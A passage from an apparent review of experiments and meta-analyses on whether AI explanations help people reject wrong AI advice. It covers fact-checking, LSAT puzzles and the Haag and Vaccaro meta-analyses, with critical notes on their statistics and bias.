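The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used a newer model, GPT-5.1. The 240 participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made them follow correct recommendations more often, as highlighted words had done with hotel reviews, but did not noticeably help them reject wrong ones. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong recommendations without explanations and 37.7% with explanations.

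Another feature of the same interface more clearly increased overreliance. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts from the AI, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. They followed right recommendations more often (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but overrode fewer wrong ones (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the two verdicts agreed or not. Participants still treated agreement as confirmation, but disagreement did not make them more sceptical. Those who saw both the separate verdicts and written explanations overrode 35.4% of wrong recommendations, compared with 43.8% among those who saw a single verdict and no text.

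#### Text beside the evidence

For tasks such as fact-checking, an interface can also show the documents behind a verdict. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Sun and colleagues studied how people use these documents. Their 208 participants assessed a language model's verdicts on eight claims and could click to open the two documents the model had used. One group read an explanation of the verdict. A second read an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, for example because the documents contradicted each other. A third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage.

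All groups considered the documents the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. But people who read explanations used the documents less, and turned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents. This suggests that text explanations could cause overreliance, because a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict gives people little reason to open the documents. However, people who use the documents less don't necessarily accept more wrong verdicts.

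In the first pilot sessions, participants had to decide whether each claim was true. The evidence was so useful that they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. Participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, so the links may have worked partly by making some answers look better supported than others.

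#### An exception for logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for written explanations, but only for one of two tasks. The first task was RAVEN matrices, puzzles in which people find the missing panel of a visual pattern. In an initial study, 27 people were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, a pattern also seen among the fraud analysts.

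In a second study with 100 people, the AI was right about six of ten puzzles. When the AI was wrong, people who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the correct answer in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The predictions in the two groups came from different models, so some mistakes may have been easier to spot than others. People who saw heatmaps of the influential parts of the puzzle were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer.

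The other task used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission exam. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, again getting six out of ten right, and 80 people took part.

| What participants saw | AI right: followed it | AI wrong: found the correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
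| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They were also the only group to outperform the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Highlighted words and bar charts rarely had this effect in earlier experiments.

Fok and Weld's argument about verification may explain these results. The answer to an LSAT question, unlike a prediction about reoffending, follows from a short passage, so a reader can check each step of a written argument against the passage and find the step that fails. A RAVEN puzzle also has a checkable answer, but matching sentences about shapes to a grid of pictures is hard work, and written directions had helped little in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes. But this explanation came after the results, and Cohen and colleagues did not measure how much effort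 checking took.

The LSAT result also needs replication. Each group had only 20 people, and each person saw four wrong answers from the AI. The paper reports the same test statistics for accuracy and for finding the correct answer when the AI was wrong, so one set is probably a copying error, and the statistical support for the second result is unclear. Even in the best group, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

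In Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment with LSAT questions, written arguments lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. Cohen and colleagues used expert explanations from that experiment, but participants in their study who read them corrected more of the AI's mistakes than those who saw only its answer (36.2% compared with 27.5%). With 20 people per group, this difference could be due to chance.

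## What meta-analyses find

Most experiments on explanations are too small to detect a change in accuracy of one or two percentage points. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate such small effects. Because the tasks differ, researchers first express each result in standard deviations:

$$g=\frac{\text{mean accuracy with explanations}-\text{mean accuracy of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of participants' accuracy}}.$$

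They then average the values of $g$, giving more weight to more precise results. The pooled effects below come from random-effects models, which allow the true effect to differ between experiments. Participants' accuracy often has a standard deviation of around ten percentage points, so $g=0.1$ means roughly one more correct decision in 100.

The result depends heavily on the comparison group. In the earlier worked example, with a standard deviation of ten points, $g$ for the group with explanations is 1.5 if the comparison group had no help. It is 0.5 if the comparison group saw only the recommendations, and only this second figure measures what explanations add.

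### Explained advice compared with advice alone

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) started from 393 articles but could use only nine. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) included 14 articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) included 27 ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). The table gives the pooled effects on accuracy with 95% confidence intervals.

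| Meta-analysis | Explained advice compared with no advice | Explained advice compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

In the 2026 figures, explained advice improves accuracy by about five percentage points over no advice (4,589 participants), but by only about one point over advice alone (7,706 participants). The two columns draw on partly different experiments, so the difference between them is inexact, but the AI's advice clearly accounts for most of the gain. Haag writes in the abstract of his 2024 paper that explanations are "not the decisive driver" of the improvement.

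The estimate of 0.09 stayed the same between 2024 and 2026, but it became statistically significant because additional experiments narrowed the interval. The interval may now be too narrow because Haag pooled 68 comparisons as if they were independent, although many came from the same experiment and shared a task and an AI. He split up shared comparison groups to avoid counting the same people several times, but this only partly corrects for the dependence between comparisons.

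Effects also differ between experiments. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74, or between a loss of about six percentage points and a gain of about seven. In the larger 2026 collection, most of the variation came from five unusual comparisons, and removing them left the pooled effect almost unchanged at 0.10.

### The estimate for feature importance

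Haag also estimated the effect of feature-importance explanations separately. Compared with advice alone, the effect was 0.06 (interval −0.05 to 0.18) in the 2024 paper and 0.11 (interval 0.02 to 0.19) in the 2026 article. The later estimate is statistically significant but amounts to only about one percentage point.

In 2026, the effect was −0.02 for counterfactuals and 0.07 for similar cases, and neither was significant. The three explanation types did not differ significantly ($p=0.49$), and the intervals for these two are much wider than for feature importance, so the results don't show that feature importance works better. Haag's feature-importance category is also broad, covering heatmaps on photographs of mushrooms and strawberries as well as highlighted words and bar charts.

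The 2022 meta-analysis has less evidence on feature importance than its title suggests. Only four of its 11 comparisons between advice with explanations and advice alone tested feature-importance explanations, and their effects ranged from −0.49 to 0.01. Three of the four came from the toxicity experiment by Carton, Mei and Resnick, and the fourth had nine people in each group. The two largest gains came from explanations using similar cases and if-then rules in an insulin-dosing task, with 15 people in each explanation group.

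The meta-analyses also use different definitions of an explanation. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, one group saw recommendations with confidence scores. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, which left no group with advice alone for comparison. Haag treated this group as having advice alone, so he could include the experiments. If confidence scores help people, his choice makes explanations look less useful.

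Neither collection includes Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, which found a large gain from highlighting words. Adding it would probably raise the estimate for feature importance, but would not show that people had become better at rejecting the AI's mistakes.

### Larger gains in weaker studies

Haag assessed every study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials. The checklist covers, for instance, whether researchers assigned participants to groups at random, excluded any afterwards or reported results selectively. He rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk.

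| Risk of bias | Effect of explanations compared with advice alone |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

The differences between these groups were significant ($p=0.02$). Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (interval −0.01 to 0.15). In the 2024 paper, the high-risk studies also reported the largest gains (0.38), but the effect was slightly lower in studies with some concerns (−0.02) than in low-risk studies (0.07). The evidence therefore better supports an exaggerated effect in the few high-risk studies than a steady increase with risk of bias.

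Haag doesn't report the effect of feature importance in low-risk studies alone, so the estimate of 0.11 may be too high. He was also more lenient than the checklist, rating a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a published analysis plan. He argues that such plans are uncommon in many of the fields involved. A statistical test showed no sign that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished.

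Some of the figures behind these estimates may also be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues had to derive many standard deviations from published charts and intervals. For Liu, Lai and Tan's recidivism tasks, they give a standard deviation of 15.0 percentage points for people with explanations but only 4.7 for people working alone. They seem to have divided the unaided group among several comparisons and then used the reduced group size to calculate its standard deviation. A standard deviation that is too small makes an effect look too large, so their estimate of 0.59 is probably somewhat too high. Haag reused their figures for some studies.

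### Are explanations better suited to text?

Schemmer and colleagues report that AI support with explanations helps more with text than with tables of data. The effect relative to people working alone was 0.72 for text and 0.01 for tables.

The difference between text and tabular data mostly reflects the tasks studied. Seven of the eight comparisons that used tabular data involved predictions about defendants, and their effects range from −0.45 to 0.08. The eighth involved income prediction, and its effect of 0.78 is slightly above the average for text. The recidivism experiments showed that advice from small models can't make predictions about defendants much more accurate. The analysis also used people without advice as the comparison group, so it can't show whether explanations themselves work better with text.

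### Combinations of humans and AI

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined when people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone, which they call synergy (another term for complementary performance). They pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse (interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of human and AI. According to MIT Sloan's announcement of the results (2024), combinations often fell short on decisions and showed more promise on creative tasks.

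Whether the shortfall is evidence of overreliance depends on who is better at the task. If the AI is better, people who accept every recommendation match its accuracy. In a yes-or-no task, people can fall below it only by rejecting more right recommendations than wrong ones. If the person is better, overreliance can cause a shortfall by leading them to give up right answers for the AI's wrong ones.

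The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the human's ability, the AI's ability and the type of task affected synergy. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that synergy tended to be positive in studies that combined explanations with feedback on the correct answers, and negative in studies that gave explanations without feedback. The proposed reason is that feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable.

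That is plausible, but comparing different studies can't establish it. Bansal et al. and Alufaisan et al. both gave feedback after every case, yet adding explanations to the AI's advice did not significantly improve accuracy in either experiment. To test the idea, researchers would need to vary feedback and explanations separately in one experiment.

### The self-updating analysis of 2026

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since automated this work for generative AI. Language-model agents search for and select papers, extract results and update the estimates. The version of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 meta-analysis.

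| | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI compared with human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Human with AI compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The overall pattern is the same. The larger shortfall in 2026 doesn't show that combinations have got worse, because the intervals overlap widely and the estimate shrinks to −0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes could be used for this comparison, since most experiments did not test the AI alone.

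The new result on explanations is more favourable, as people gained more from AI when it provided an explanation ($p=0.002$). But this gain is measured relative to people who had no AI help, and it is compared across different experiments. The gain was also larger where the AI was better than people at the task, which was more often the case for decision tasks. If explanations were more common in experiments where the AI was better, they would appear helpful even if they added nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for testing many factors and call these differences descriptive.

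*AutoAnalysis* also can't confirm or overturn the findings about LIME and SHAP displays, because it excludes simple predictive models, small classifiers and simulated AI. Unlike those displays, explanations from language models can contain arguments that people can check.

The automation needs more testing. A second agent, based on a model from another company, matched 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. The researchers' own checks were similarly small. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people working alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

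### Accuracy without overreliance rates

None of these meta-analyses pools overreliance rates. Haag pooled accuracy, and so did Schemmer and colleagues, but accuracy can rise even when people accept more wrong recommendations. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a gain of one percentage point, about the size of the pooled effect, could mean that the share of wrong recommendations people accept fell by 5 points while the share of right ones stayed the same. It could also mean that the share of wrong ones rose by 5 points and the share of right ones by 2.5.

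The averages leave out some effects found in individual studies. Haag summarises a hotel-review experiment by Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024) in which the type of highlighting made no significant difference to accuracy. But highlighting evidence both for and against the AI's prediction reduced overreliance compared with highlighting only the supporting evidence. In an investment game by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), LIME explanations sometimes made people rely too much on wrong predictions and lowered accuracy. In the toxicity experiment, according to Schemmer and colleagues, highlights tended to make people miss more toxic comments but wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. These two changes partly cancel out in an accuracy score.

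Schemmer and colleagues reviewed the evidence on reliance narratively. They cite three of their nine articles as evidence that explanations make people accept AI advice more often, and only one as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. That article used explanations based on similar examples and rules, not feature importance. This count is consistent with the experiments that used highlighted words, but it covers only a few papers and doesn't estimate how much overreliance changes.

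Pooling overreliance rates would be difficult, because many papers don't report them and the others use different denominators. To make the studies more alike, Haag also left out the least accurate model from an experiment on offensive tweets. This reduced the chance of seeing harm in that experiment, because accepting more of a model's advice does the most damage when the model is often wrong.

#### Why the fraud analysts are missing

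Most participants are laypeople. All the studies in the 2022 meta-analysis took place online, and only one of the 27 articles in Haag's 2026 analysis includes a medical population. Several of the articles concern loans, but none concerns payment fraud.

The meta-analyses by Haag and by Schemmer and colleagues excluded experiments in which the same people worked with several kinds of support. In such experiments, people may improve with practice or carry habits from one condition to the next. But professionals are scarce, so researchers often have to use the same few in every condition. Both payment experiments relied on the same three analysts, so this rule would exclude them. The rule makes the pooled experiments easier to compare, but it also excludes much of the evidence from professionals.

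The choice of participants may matter. In *AutoAnalysis*, people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants did ($p<0.001$). However, that result concerns the benefit of generative AI over no help, and many of the other participants were not professionals in the task. It gives no basis for predicting whether a fraud analyst or a judge would accept more wrong recommendations after seeing a SHAP chart.
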